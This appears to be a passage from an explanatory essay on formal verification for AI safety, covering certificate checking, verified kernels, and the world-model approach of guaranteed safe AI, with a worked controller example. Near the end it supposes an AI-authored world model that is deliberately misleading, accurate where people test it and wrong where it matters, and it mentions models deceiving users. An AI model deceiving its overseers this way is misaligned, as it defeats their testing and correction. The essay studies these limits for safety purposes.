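George and colleagues demonstrated certificate checking on a handwritten-digit classifier with about 650 parameters. The classifier reads 8 × 8 pixel images, and their checker certified 318 of 360 test images. Ladner and colleagues report that an ACAS Xu network has 13,000 parameters, and the largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million. The larger version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has 671 billion, about 50 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The leading AI companies do not usually publish the sizes of their newest models.

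The lack of formal specifications is a bigger obstacle than size. Murray notes that researchers have recently applied Lipschitz-based certification to networks with billions of parameters, since checking each input takes so little compute. But those certificates concern small changes to an input. A proof that changing a few pixels can't alter a label doesn't show whether a language model will deceive its user, and no one has a formal statement of that property to give to a verifier.

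Current verification methods work for some of the code that surrounds a frontier model. For example, an operating-system kernel that confines the model has a precise specification, and people have already verified one such kernel, seL4. A verified kernel limits what the model can access, but it doesn't limit what the model can persuade somebody to do.

### Guarantees about the outside world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to extend proofs to an AI system's effects. Their framework has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The model can allow for uncertainty by including many possible worlds. One form of the guarantee is then

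for every world m in the model, the probability of violating the specification in m is at most δ

Suppose a controller has to keep a machine at position 0. If x is its current position, the world model might be

next position = a · x − k · x

where a describes how the machine drifts and k how hard the controller pushes back. The specification is that the machine gets closer to 0 at every step, which requires a − k to lie between −1 and 1. If a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and k is 0.5, the next position is between 0.4x and 0.6x, so the proof takes one line. If a heavy load raises a to 1.6, the next position is 1.1x and the machine drifts away. The proof is still valid, but it describes a machine with a lighter load.

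Andrew Dickson (2024) makes this objection more generally in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the world also needs an accurate model of the world and accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Nobody has such a model or such measurements for the threats that worry people most, which involve biology and human society. The world model would then be by far the largest part of the trusted base, and no kernel can check it against reality.

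One reply is that the model can be deliberately cautious. With k at 0.5, the proof works for every a between −0.5 and 1.5, so the engineers can be quite wrong about a without losing the guarantee. But an AI that searches for the best controller may remove this margin. If it looks for the gentlest controller that passes for a between 0.9 and 1.1, it will choose a k just above 0.1, which fails if a rises slightly above 1.1. The engineers therefore have to put their safety margin into the specification or the range of worlds.

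The system can also monitor the world while it runs. If the measured value of *a* leaves the expected range, a simpler backup controller takes over. This works for a machine that drifts slowly, provided the backup is safe under the new conditions, but not if the first mistake is already a disaster, such as the release of a dangerous virus.

Supporters can also point out that every safety argument relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets people inspect and test those assumptions. This argument is persuasive for engineered systems with well-understood physics, where researchers have made progress. The 2026 verification competition included two benchmarks on neural networks that control physical systems, with at most six inputs and a few thousand parameters each. George and colleagues' controller example uses bounds checked in Lean to show that a measure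 of distance from the target keeps falling.

Even the certificates for ACAS Xu establish only what advice the networks give for certain positions and speeds. They don't guarantee that two aircraft will avoid each other, because that also depends on the sensors, the pilots and the other aircraft.

AI has made proofs much easier to produce, so writing the world model is likely to become the largest task. AI could write that too, but then the largest part of the trusted base would come from an untrusted author. People could test the model's predictions against measurements, but a deliberately misleading model could be accurate wherever they are likely to test it and wrong in the one situation that matters. For now, the approach is most convincing where engineers can write the model themselves and measure its error.
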